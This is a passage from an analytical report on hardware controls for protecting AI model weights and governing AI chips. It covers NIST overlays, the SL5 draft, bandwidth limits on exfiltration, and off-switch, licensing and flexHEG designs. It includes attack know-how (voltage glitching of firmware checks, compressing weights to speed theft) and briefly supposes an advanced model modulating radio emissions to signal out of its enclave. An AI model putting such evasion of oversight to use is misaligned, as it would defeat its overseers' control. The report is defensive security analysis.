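SC-49 has a software counterpart, SC-50. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues reprints NIST's comment that hardware-enforced separation provides "greater strength of mechanism" than software-enforced separation. The comment includes no measurements. It is a reasonable generalisation about attackers who already control the software, but the flaw in AMD's read-only microcode loader shows that it does not hold for all hardware.

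According to CSF Tools' *SC-49*, the control is in none of the three baselines, so an organisation can meet even the High baseline and leave separation to software. An organisation that adopts SC-49 could still choose a weak design, because NIST's text requires separation between domains without specifying which domain may set the policy. For example, an IOMMU that the host's operating system configures is hardware that separates a device from memory, so it could arguably satisfy the wording while giving no protection from the host.

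AC-5 does not close this gap either, because it divides powers among people. Two administrators with different duties may both depend on the same operating system, and an intruder who controls that system can act as either of them. The catalogue's closest equivalent to privilege separation between machines is probably AC-3(3), on mandatory access control, which prevents a program with access to information from changing the rules governing that access.

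SC-51 is the strictest of the seven about firmware. As worded in Open Security Architecture's *SC-51 Hardware-based Protection*, it requires people to turn off write protection manually for a change and turn it on again before the machine returns to work. If the write protection worked, someone with a stolen signing key could not install new firmware over the network. But if the procedure took ten minutes per accelerator, one update to 10,000 accelerators would take about 1,700 hours of labour, and a laboratory might put off urgent repairs to avoid it.

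### How the SL5 draft fills in the blanks

An overlay adapts the catalogue to one kind of system by selecting controls, filling in their blanks and adding guidance. The draft SL5 standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, is a partial overlay for laboratories that hold very capable models. Its name comes from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which defined Security Level 5 as protection that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began work in March 2025, wants laboratories to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of a decision to do so.

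This version covers only requirements that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The entries most relevant to access control are these:

| Control | What NIST leaves open | The SL5 entry |
|---|---|---|
| SC-49 | The domains that hardware must separate | The "AI accelerator secure execution environment" and the "host system" |
| AC-3(2) | The actions that need two people | Each organisation's choice, with emphasis on operations involving protected models and their keys |
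| SI-7(15) | The code that the system must authenticate | All code on accelerators in Weight Enclaves |
| SI-7(10) | The start-up firmware to protect, and the method | The same accelerators, using the manufacturer's keys and protected storage |
| IA-3 | The devices that must prove their identity | The same accelerators, before any connection |

The guidance that Thiergart and colleagues add to SC-49 matters more than the two security domains they fill in. They require the accelerator to control the settings that keep the host out, and the host must not be able to override those settings "even with privileged access". This makes the accelerator the policy owner, a role NIST's wording does not assign. A host-configured IOMMU would fail the requirement, as would any arrangement in which the host's driver decides which accelerator memory the host can read. The requirement also explains their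 criticism of Blackwell, whose isolation depends on a TEE in the host's processor.

Buyers can't add such a feature to a finished chip, so Thiergart and colleagues tell laboratories to put the requirements into purchase contracts while the chip maker is still designing the product. Before accepting a delivery, the laboratory would test a sample of the accelerators to check that the host is locked out of memory, attestation produces valid proofs, and the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

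### Two people and a list of approved programs

Under AC-3(2), two people must approve any sensitive operation on the weights, and at least one of them must hold SenL-5, the highest of the task force's five staff clearance levels. Thiergart and colleagues justify the rule by arguing that private companies cannot vet their staff as thoroughly as governments can, so a laboratory should expect that a capable state may recruit or place somebody inside it.

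The standards allow two ways to enforce the rule that more than one person must take part in an operation. With split knowledge, each person holds part of a cryptographic key, and neither part works alone. With an approval workflow, software counts the approvals and then performs the operation. An intruder who controls the workflow software, or the machine it runs on, could skip the count. The split key is therefore the better choice against a hostile administrator, provided that the parts are combined only inside protected hardware that the host cannot access.

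Two people can approve a training run but not each of the billions of memory accesses it makes, so for those the draft relies on a list of permitted programs. Weight Enclaves, the isolated groups of machines that can read protected weights, run only programs that the laboratory has tested and signed. The accelerators repeat the check on their firmware and on the individual programs that perform each mathematical operation. This would stop a common attack in which an intruder runs a copying tool.

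Thiergart and colleagues prohibit interactive coding inside the enclaves, which makes some research harder. Someone studying how a model works internally needs direct access to the weights, so they would have to get each new program tested and signed before running it. Experiments written by AI models run outside the enclaves, so these experiments cannot examine the weights directly.

Signatures do not stop a hostile host from running approved programs in a harmful order. To prevent this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest either checking the task sequence, as Ascend-CC does, or combining many operations into one large program that reviewers have examined as a whole. They are unsure whether either will work for ordinary training and research.

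### The bandwidth limit, worked through

The draft's most distinctive control is a hardware limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave, whatever the data is and whoever sends it. Thiergart and colleagues require this limit in case the other controls fail. With the limit in place, the time needed to copy out a model is its size divided by the permitted rate. The draft gives no figures, so the sizes and rates below are illustrative.

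A model with a trillion weights at 16 bits each occupies 2,000 GB. If outbound data is limited to 100 kilobytes per second, copying out the whole model takes about 231 days. An attacker would probably compress the weights first. At 4 bits each, they occupy 500 GB and take about 58 days to copy out, and the model may lose only a little of its ability.

The same limit applies to the model's legitimate answers. The last column of the table assumes that a token takes 4 bytes and that each user, or each AI agent working inside the laboratory, receives 50 tokens per second.

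| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy 2,000 GB | Time to copy 500 GB | Users served at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 6 days | 5,000 |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 58 days | 500 |
| 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 50 |

A laboratory can also set the limit according to the delay it wants. Keeping even the compressed model inside the enclave for a year would require a limit of about 16 kilobytes per second, enough for roughly 80 users. Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to work within a low limit, such as placing programs that need a lot of data inside the enclave, or removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves it.

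These times assume that the attacker uses the whole allowance. In practice legitimate traffic takes up much of it, and an attacker who used only a tenth of the limit to avoid notice would need ten times as long. Spreading copies of the model across several enclaves can shorten the time. If four enclaves each held a copy and had a separate limit of 100 kilobytes per second, an attacker inside all four could send a quarter of the compressed weights from each and finish in about two weeks. A sensible limit would therefore apply to all copies of a model together.

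Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the bandwidth limit works only if the model is far larger than the outputs that must be sent out. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying out an 8-billion-weight model stored at 16 bits would take under two days, and copying out a 10-megabyte collection of research code would take under two minutes.

The same limit also makes training across several sites very difficult. A full set of gradients for the trillion-weight model is as large as the model itself, so one exchange between two enclaves would take 231 days. Larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues speculate about carrying gradients between buildings once a day. They describe the effect on distributed training as an open question. Exempting physical media also gives thieves another target, because a few drives could hold the whole model.

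Even so, a byte limit at the enclave boundary is one of the best cases for fixed hardware. The circuit only has to count bytes, not recognise weights, identify users or interpret a policy, so it can be small enough to test thoroughly, as Anderson required. A single limit covers thousands of machines. Software that took over every accelerator in the enclave still could not raise the limit, as long as the setting cannot be changed from inside.

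The limit applies only to the connections where it is installed. Electronic equipment also gives off radio signals, and Thiergart and colleagues worry that an advanced model might deliberately vary them to send a message. They would put the enclave's racks in shielded enclosures that weaken signals over a wide range of frequencies by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

### What the chip maker can still change

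The accelerator relies on manufacturer-signed firmware to deny its host access. Under SC-49, the host no longer controls the memory policy, but the laboratory does not fully control it either, because the manufacturer writes the code that determines when to shut the host out and only the manufacturer can change it. This makes the manufacturer a policy owner in the sense used throughout this report, though it may not be recognized as one.

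The laboratory still has some control over firmware, because the SL5 network has no outside connection and new versions arrive only when laboratory staff bring them in. Attestation shows which version each accelerator runs, so the laboratory can withhold weights from accelerators running a version it distrusts. However, it can't fix a fault itself if the manufacturer is slow to act, and it has little means of detecting a back door in a version with a genuine signature. The acceptance tests would confirm that the chip rejects unsigned firmware, but this gives no protection if an attacker has the signing key.

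For the encrypted links between buildings, Thiergart and colleagues reduce this kind of dependence by requiring two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, so that a fault or back door in one leaves the other working. They don't require anything similar in accelerators, where it would be hard to arrange because two chips cannot be layered to protect the same unencrypted weights.

Requiring a second signature would be easier. If the accelerator accepted only firmware signed by both the manufacturer and the laboratory, a stolen manufacturer's key would not be enough to install a hostile version. The draft does not require this, but its two-person rule lets each organisation choose which actions to cover, and a laboratory could include firmware updates. SC-51 would serve a similar purpose by requiring someone to be present for firmware changes. Neither SC-51 nor AC-25 appears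 in this version, but the full overlay may still include them because it will draw on much larger existing sets of controls.

It is reasonable to leave the manufacturer in charge of firmware, because updates are how flaws like AMD's get repaired, and because the manufacturer also designed the circuits, so no firmware rule can fully protect a laboratory that distrusts it. The second reason is weaker when the threat is a thief who has stolen the manufacturer's signing key, since the thief does not control the circuits. Requiring a second signature would therefore be worthwhile even for a laboratory that trusts its manufacturer completely.

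### NIST's own overlays

NIST is also adapting its catalogue to AI, more slowly and for more ordinary users. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The change took effect on 20 October and did not alter earlier documents. Despite the name, one of the overlays covers programs that predict machine failures or screen job applications.

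In an annotated outline, NIST (2026) planned five reports: an overview, then overlays for predictive AI, generative AI, AI developers and AI agents. It planned to release public drafts of the first two by the third quarter of the US fiscal year (April to June 2026) and to finalize the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project's page, updated on 20 October 2026, lists an August 2025 concept paper and the January outline but no public draft.

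The outline shows how differently two groups can adapt SC-7(10), which requires an organisation to prevent data from leaving without permission. Thiergart and colleagues interpret it as a physical limit on bandwidth, because they are defending against an attacker who wants the model's weights. NIST is more concerned with someone who uses a predictive model in the normal way and infers from its answers what was in the training data. It advises testing for such attacks, which a bandwidth limit would hardly affect because the answers are so small.

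NIST's version of AC-6 is more relevant here. It applies least privilege to programs and AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving each training pipeline and inference service its own identity, with access only to particular datasets, models and machines. These identities would exist in software, though. NIST's proposed controls for predictive AI don't include SC-49, SC-51 or AC-25. The list is incomplete, and it is written for organisations that already meet the Moderate baseline and may rent their models, so a requirement about chip design would not fit.

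The overlay for AI developers is more likely to cover model weights. NIST plans, "resources pending", to link the SP 800-53 controls to the parts of a model that matter most for security. The overlays will be optional, and NIST tells organisations to use "as many – or as few – suggestions" as suit them.

Two other NIST documents cover the machines themselves. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, adapted the catalogue to supercomputers. In its call for comments on the draft, NIST (2025) described supercomputers as basic infrastructure for large-scale AI training. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, then looked at how AI data centres differ. Their draft came out on 27 July and was open for comment until 25 September.

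Mondaq reports that the data-centre draft makes security a shared duty of operators, tenants and model owners, with more emphasis on operators. This makes sense for outside attacks, since operators run most of the equipment. It does less to protect customers from a dishonest operator, who can ignore the guidance, so those customers need a check the operator cannot alter.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* also favours overlays, but notes that existing standards focus on traffic entering and leaving a data centre, whereas training moves very large amounts of data between machines inside it. Gradients passing from one accelerator to another do not go through a firewall at the edge. The SL5 draft deals with part of this problem by requiring accelerators to authenticate each other and encrypt the links between them without relying on the host.

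### A separate decision about release

Attestation normally takes place before a job begins, and the model owner then trusts the machine with everything the job produces. Das (2026) argues in *Beyond Attestation* that releasing the output requires a separate decision, because a genuine program on a genuine chip may compute something that the person requesting it has no right to receive.

His example is a business partner who may query a model and, for a limited evaluation, may also receive 100 sets of detailed scores that show how likely the model considered each possible next token. These scores are useful to anyone who wants to train an imitation, because they contain much more information than the answer alone. When the partner asks for the hundredth set, the system works as follows:

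1. The model computes the scores, which stay inside the protected environment.
2. A validator checks the model, the type of output, the person asking, the destination and the number of sets already released.
3. The validator uses up one unit of the allowance, moving the count from 99 to 100. This happens in a single step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both take the last unit.
4. A gate at the exit checks an authorisation that is valid only for this release, and lets the scores out.

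On the next request, the model may still do the computation, but the scores are not released. If the attacker then restores an old copy of the virtual machine, in which the count was 20, the true count must remain at 100, so it has to be stored where the restored software cannot reach it.

In terms of the access matrix, Das adds a right to release, which runs out with use and which neither the job nor the host can renew. The memory mechanisms in published specifications have no equivalent. This right also complements the SL5 bandwidth limit, which counts bytes regardless of their meaning. A full set of scores for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, at 2 bytes each, takes 200 kilobytes per output token, about 50,000 times the size of the token itself. A low bandwidth limit would therefore slow the theft of scores, but it would also slow a partner entitled to them, while Das's gate could distinguish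 between the two.

The drawback of Das's gate is its complexity. A byte counter tracks one number, whereas the gate has to track users, destinations, types of output and allowances, and a mistake in any of them could let data through. Every other exit, including DMA, debugging ports and the direct links between accelerators, also has to obey the gate's decision, and Das accepts that the design fails if one does not. He also leaves open what should happen if the system crashes after using up a unit but before confirming the release. Giving the unit back might allow a second release, and keeping it could deny the partner something they were owed.

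Das allows the gate to be an ordinary program, part of a TEE, accelerator firmware or a dedicated circuit, but he warns operators not to present the software version as giving the same assurance as the hardware one. He argues that the checks need not slow inference much, because one authorisation can cover a stream of tokens within set limits. He reports no implementation or timings.

The document also has modest standing, since Das is an independent inventor and anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, whose rules allow citing such drafts only as work in progress. The draft defines no protocol or data format, does not try to stop people from training on ordinary answers, and expires on 10 March 2027 unless someone replaces it.

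### Whose judgement the standards record

Like other standards, the SL5 draft records expert judgement rather than test results. It does not report any trial in which attackers faced the controls it describes, and the machine it describes does not yet exist. The judgement may still be good, since the task force has a technical group of about 100 people, including engineers from AI laboratories and government security specialists. The people it thanks include OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, though this does not mean that they endorse every requirement.

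*AI Security Priorities*, the 2026 research agenda, describes more explicitly how it collected opinions. It drew on structured interviews with leaders in industry, government and civil society, and the results were then refined at a workshop. More than 20 people took part. The participants scored possible areas of work for importance and cost-effectiveness, and specialists then wrote the detailed proposal for each area.

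Participants ranked confidential computing fourth in importance, behind a national strategy to deter attacks on AI, better sharing of information about incidents, and rules for what AI agents may do. They ranked a tamper-proof module for weights eighth. Neither was among the six areas they thought most cost-effective, where a library of security resources came first and standards for expert attack testing second. The two rankings are reasonably consistent, because hardware protection could prevent a very serious loss but takes years and a great deal of money, whereas a library of resources is cheap.

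With only 20 participants, a gap of one or two places means little, and another group might have put confidential computing second or seventh. The ranking is decent evidence that well-placed people consider the work important, but it doesn't show whether the checks belong in circuits or firmware, because participants didn't rank those options.

The agenda also discloses its authors' commercial interests. Three authors work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells attack testing and security audits to AI laboratories and governments. Two of them are co-founders who hold shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. According to the disclosure, Irregular could gain business from the recommendations on attack testing, auditing, public investment and security standards,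 and Watertight AI could benefit from agent oversight. Confidential computing is not listed, so the declared interests are less relevant to its ranking than to the high ranking of attack testing.

RAND, which employs several of the other authors, arranged independent reviews to deal with these conflicts. The reviewers received the full disclosure and had to consider whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could have favoured the companies. Independent review is a better safeguard than disclosure alone, although reviewers of a finished paper cannot easily tell which priorities different interviewees would have raised.

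The agenda and the SL5 draft are also not fully independent of each other. Gil Gekker, Omer Nevo and Vijay Bolina co-wrote the agenda, and Thiergart and colleagues thank all three for contributing to the draft. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, appears in the acknowledgements of both. Agreement between the two documents about hardware protection is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be.

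## Proposed chips that enforce rules on their own operator

Security standards for AI help a laboratory keep intruders away from its own chips. Several proposed designs would also let an outside party decide what the operator of an AI chip may do with it. The operator is then the controlled target, and the policy owner may be a regulator or a group of governments. Because the operator has the hardware in its own building and can take its time attacking it, these designs need stronger protection against tampering than the products on sale today.

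Chips that enforce rules on their own operator are mostly still proposals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point readiness scale. It puts hardware off-switches in the "requires R&D" category, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It gives joint control of training runs by several parties the lowest rating, "speculative".

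### Licences in firmware

The simplest design is a firmware update. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, wanted to make smuggled or stolen AI chips useless by having them stop unless a regulator keeps renewing their licences. A licence is a small signed file that names one chip and allows it a certain number of clock cycles. It works as follows:

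1. The chip starts up and verifies the manufacturer's signature on its firmware.
2. The firmware looks for a licence that carries the regulator's signature, names this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before.
3. It records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the permitted cycles to an allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence.

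Petrie's example licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. At 2 billion cycles per second, that lasts just under six days.

Adding licensing to existing chips through a firmware update is attractive because it could be done quickly. Petrie estimated that it could take less than a year if the chips had signed firmware, a block on reinstalling old versions, and memory that an attacker cannot easily rewrite. The H100 appears to have all three, based on NVIDIA's documentation. Owners of chips already sold would have little reason to install the update, so Petrie suggested making it a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips.

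These chips are most vulnerable to physical attack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes the usual method, in which an attacker loads altered firmware and disturbs the chip's power supply at the exact moment the chip checks the firmware's signature. On a chip without defences against this, the check can wrongly pass, and the attacker then controls everything the firmware was supposed to enforce.

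The safest place to record used licences is a set of one-way fuses, but Petrie thought a chip might have only tens or hundreds to spare. If a chip had 100 fuses, used one per licence and worked for five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days. A regulator who wanted to stop the chips in an emergency might have to wait that long, or longer if the owner had saved up unused licences.

The firmware also contains the regulator's public key, which the chip uses to check that licences are genuine. Whoever signs the firmware can therefore replace the key or remove the check, so the regulator owns the policy only while the chip maker cooperates.

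No chip maker appears to have released such firmware. In April 2026, two years after the proposal, Ansari still rated remote disablement as needing research and development. Work since the proposal consists of NVIDIA software that reports where chips are and more secure designs that exist only on paper.

### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposed moving the licence check from firmware into circuits and repeating it thousands of times across the chip. Each copy, which he calls a security block, performs a small but essential task, such as addition or sending data left or right. Each block has its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. When the allowance runs out, the block stops working and the chip's calculations go wrong.

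To get a licence, a block generates a 128-bit random number, and the operator passes it to the authoriser, who signs a licence for that number. The block verifies the signature with a public key built into its wiring. An old licence won't match a new random number, so the block doesn't need a record of past licences. The operator has to keep renewing permission because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place.

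The circuit that verifies signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie puts the whole block at under 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

An attacker has to defeat the firmware's signature check only once, but would have to disable most of the security blocks without damaging the logic they perform. Focused ion beam machines can edit finished circuits, but most are too coarse for the features on current AI chips. Designers can also make tampering harder by putting the transistors that do the checking right next to the ones that do the useful work.

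For illustration, suppose the attacker has to edit 5,000 blocks, each edit takes ten minutes, and each has a one in a thousand chance of ruining the chip. Editing a single chip would take about 35 days, and the chip would survive less than 1 per cent of the time. A better-equipped attacker would do better, but would have to repeat the work for every chip, and Petrie's main aim is to stop people unlocking 10,000 or more.

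Spreading the check across many blocks doesn't protect against a mistake that all the blocks share, or against theft of the signing key. Either would unlock every block at once, and nobody can replace a key that is part of the wiring. Petrie therefore suggests different keys for different batches of chips and several kinds of block on each chip, including one that uses a long shared secret and no cryptography. The main kind of block stores no secret that could be extracted, unlike the AMD processors with the EntrySign flaw. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip with no protective boundary around them.

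The design also has practical drawbacks. Each round of licensing sends out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers per chip. For 10,000 chips that is 100 megabytes, which would take about 17 minutes to send at the limit of 100 kilobytes per second used earlier to illustrate the SL5 draft. Petrie accepts that operators of isolated data centres may worry about data leaking out in this traffic. A flaw in the blocks could also permanently stop legitimate work.

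*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) raises another objection to off-switches: not every threat calls for a complete halt, and a shutdown disrupts other work on the same system. It proposes hardware that slows AI work by degrees and is inaccessible to the AI model. Petrie suggests that later versions of his blocks might license particular models or jobs, but he has not designed them.

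### Flexible guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would enforce more detailed rules. James Petrie and Onni Aarne set out the technical design in April 2025 for ARIA, a British government research agency. They aim to let an AI developer prove a claim about its chips, such as how much computation a training run used, without showing anyone the model. Chips with the full system could also refuse work that breaks an agreed rule.

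The rules run on a Guarantee Processor, a small chip or part of a chip that monitors the accelerator. It can sign a certificate that a job met the rules, and in the stronger versions it can block a job that breaks them. It would be much smaller and simpler than the accelerator, so its makers could publish the design for outsiders to inspect. It would accept a new rule only after enough members of a predetermined group had approved it, and an update could change how the group approves later updates. FlexHEG is therefore much less rigid than fuses, but the operator still cannot change the rules.

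In the "interlock" version, the Guarantee Processor sits on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. It can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box, whereas a processor that only monitors the accelerator depends on accurate reports from it. The Guarantee Processor also encrypts whatever leaves the accelerator. To form a cluster, the operator declares which accelerators will exchange data. The Guarantee Processors then request permission from an outside authority, or check their own list, and share keys only with approved partners. This would restrict gradients to accelerators in the same job, a rule that none of the published memory mechanisms can express.

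The cost depends on how much traffic passes through the interlock. The proposal includes a rough estimate of the computing power needed for encryption, as a share of what an H100 can do:

| Traffic to encrypt | Data per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| PCIe bus, which leads to the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |
| Direct links between GPUs | 900 GB | 3% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |

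Dedicated circuits might do the work with less overhead. These are calculations, though, and Ansari points out that the published literature has not settled how much overhead passing all of a chip's traffic through one processor would add.

Outsiders could build an interlock without the chip maker's help by replacing the network card, which already carries the traffic between servers. The new card would miss data that GPUs in the same server exchange over direct links. The largest training runs use many servers, so much of their data would still pass through the card, but a job small enough to run on one server could avoid it completely. Large cloud companies also have their own network hardware, which would be expensive to replace.

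The other main part is the Secure Enclosure, a case that protects the Guarantee Processor from physical tampering such as drilling or probing. A tamper-evident case shows inspectors that somebody has opened it, which is enough for checking claims about past work. Controlling future work requires a case that responds to tampering. A wire mesh in the wall could detect a breach, and the device could then destroy the accelerator by discharging capacitors into it, setting thousands of one-time fuses or igniting a tiny reactive charge. The sensors would need a battery to keep working if an attacker cut the power first. The case would also have to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single B200.

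Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break the best existing enclosures, though they can't estimate the cost per device. Ansari argues that evidence of tampering is the right standard anyway, as it is for nuclear inspections. That standard seems reasonable for a treaty whose members allow inspectors in, but it would not stop a government that had decided to break the treaty openly.

The proposal's timetable looks optimistic. It aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, but by its own estimate chip makers would need one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and older chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering. Even if every maker had begun in April 2025, the process would have taken until about the end of 2028 at best. Only replacement parts or firmware could have met the goal. The one prototype the proposal mentions takes detailed measurements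 of an accelerator's power use, which are useful evidence about what kind of job is running but far from an interlock.

### A module that can only run the model

The secure weight module, which the participants in *AI Security Priorities* ranked eighth in importance, would protect a model from theft rather than restrict computation in general. It would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant device with no operating system, hypervisor or driver. The operator could use it only through a small set of inference commands.

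The weights would go into memory that can be written only once, and inputs, intermediate values and answers would have a separate area. Fixed circuits would connect the two so that the accelerator could use the weights but not copy them out, and an independent monitor would raise a fault if the chip did anything unexpected. The agenda suggests that a chip with so few functions may be simple enough for a mathematical proof of its main security properties, which is probably impractical for an ordinary processor with billions of transistors.

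This design would effectively rule out training, although the agenda does not say so. Write-once memory cannot hold weights that keep changing, and inference-only commands provide no way to exchange gradients or save copies of the unfinished model. A laboratory would therefore train its model elsewhere and load the finished weights into the modules. The training cluster would need its own protection, and the agenda separately recommends research on confidential training. Researchers who study a model's internal workings could not use the modules either.

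A weight module must still output answers, and a rival can train an imitation on enough of them. The agenda proposes returning only the few likeliest next tokens, hiding the model's reasoning, adding noise and watching for suspicious patterns of questions. It acknowledges that nobody has yet proved how much an inference interface leaks, as cryptographers have done for the devices that guard secret keys. A weight module also needs the equivalent of a full GPU, while those devices contain fairly simple circuits. The agenda sets a target of less than 10 per cent slowdown and estimates that a finished product will take several years.

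| Design | Policy owner | Where the check runs | Main weakness | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | A regulator, while the chip maker cooperates | Firmware | Physical attack on one signature check | About a year, by a 2024 estimate |
| Embedded off-switches | Whoever holds the signing keys | Thousands of small circuits | A stolen key, or an error common to all the blocks | Several years |
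| Flexible guarantees | A predetermined group of approvers | A separate processor in a protective case | One processor and one case to defeat | 3.7 to 7.9 years if built into accelerators |
| Secure weight module | Not settled | Circuits in an inference-only chip | Imitation of the model from its answers | Several years |

### Who should own the policy

The developer is the natural policy owner when the aim is to protect weights, since it has the most to lose from theft. It is a poor choice for rules about dangerous models because it could approve its own exceptions. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that competition may push companies to release models before they have properly assessed the risks.

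The chip maker is the policy owner by default. The 2026 agenda notes that a secure weight module may need a different arrangement. Petrie opposed letting chip makers decide who gets a licence, because refusing a customer would bring them bad publicity, but he thought they could distribute licences that a regulator had approved. O'Gara and colleagues point out that chip makers could use enforcement for their own purposes. NVIDIA, for example, could stop customers from breaching its terms by training AI on its cheaper gaming cards.

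O'Gara and colleagues favour rules that democratic governments agree on. They also warn that governments could use the same mechanisms for surveillance or to suppress legitimate work. Ansari regards the main objection to remote disablement as political, because a state that could switch off chips in other countries would have leverage that many governments would refuse to accept.

Joint ownership tries to avoid all these problems. Petrie suggested in 2024 that each licence might need signatures from all of several regulators, or from some fraction of them, such as two-thirds. Suppose nine regulators each hold a key and a licence needs six signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys to forge a licence, but any four regulators could stop the chips by refusing to sign or by being unreachable. Requiring all nine signatures would make forgery harder but give every regulator a veto.

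If the approvers deadlock, chips with off-switches stop, while chips with flexible guarantees could keep following the existing rules until the approvers agreed on new ones. Aarne and Petrie's companion report on treaties, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), includes updates that expire and a baseline set of rules that serves as a fallback and "bill of rights". Depending on what the baseline allowed, operators could keep working through a dispute. The baseline would also limit how much a hostile majority could take away.

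Ansari found no prototype of joint control over training runs. Nobody has settled who would choose the signatories, how they would manage the keys, or how long a training run would wait for a signature.

### Back doors

In August 2025 NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or back doors. He argued that hackers and hostile actors would exploit such features, which would also damage trust in American technology. NVIDIA had a commercial interest in reassuring foreign customers, but his technical point is sound. Petrie's own list of threats includes an attacker who destroys all the signing keys, which would permanently disable every chip that needed them. He recommends storing the keys securely, keeping backups in several countries or regions, and issuing licences that last for days so that a short outage does no harm.

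Customers already have to trust NVIDIA to sign their chips' firmware, but today's chips keep working if NVIDIA does nothing, while a chip with an off-switch stops working unless somebody acts.

Proponents suggest several ways to address the fear that a government would hide a back door in the design. One is to publish the design. Aarne and Petrie recommend open projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which produce root-of-trust designs that anyone can inspect. They admit that publication may not be enough, since people have long suspected the US National Security Agency of hiding weaknesses in two public encryption standards. Rival countries could therefore design the parts together and make each other justify every choice. Inspectors could also take manufactured chips apart and compare them with the published design, though they could check only a sample.

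Countries that trust each other too little for joint design could each supply a Guarantee Processor, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie estimate that this might raise the extra cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the chip's price. They add that both sides would still need to trust the case around the part that compares the results, perhaps by putting one side's case inside the other's. Duplicate processors make it much harder to grant permission secretly, because both would have to agree. They also make sabotage easier, since either side could lock the device by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Three processors that vote would reduce that danger, but it is hard to see who would supply the third.

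For many years, no scheme would cover all the world's chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) accepts that chips already in use would remain uncovered during a long transition. It compares hardware controls to door locks, which are worth having although they don't stop every burglar. The comparison works for smuggling, where each extra obstacle reduces the number of chips that get through. It is less convincing for a treaty, because one country with a large hidden stock of older chips could ignore the rules that bind everyone else.

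### Bills and tracking software

American lawmakers have focused on locating chips rather than disabling them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, but reports differ on what that version requires. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional press release, says the bill requires location checks. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) says it did not require chip makers to implement location tracking or remote shut-off.

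By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, which Congress had not yet passed. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chip makers would have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users. Neither article mentions an off-switch.

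At the end of November 2026, NVIDIA announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The software estimates a chip's location from the GPU's own readings and from network delays (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). NVIDIA does not automatically receive every customer's location data.

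Network delay is a good basis for a location check because no signal travels faster than light. An operator can add delay to make a chip look farther away than it is, but cannot make it look closer. Ansari rates this method as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that a network of several dozen reference servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method is reliable only if the chip signs its replies with a built-in key, since otherwise another computer in the approved location could answer for it. Fleet Intelligence also runs on a server that the tracked company controls, so the tracker has little privilege separation from its target. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites in person, which customers could not defeat by changing the software.
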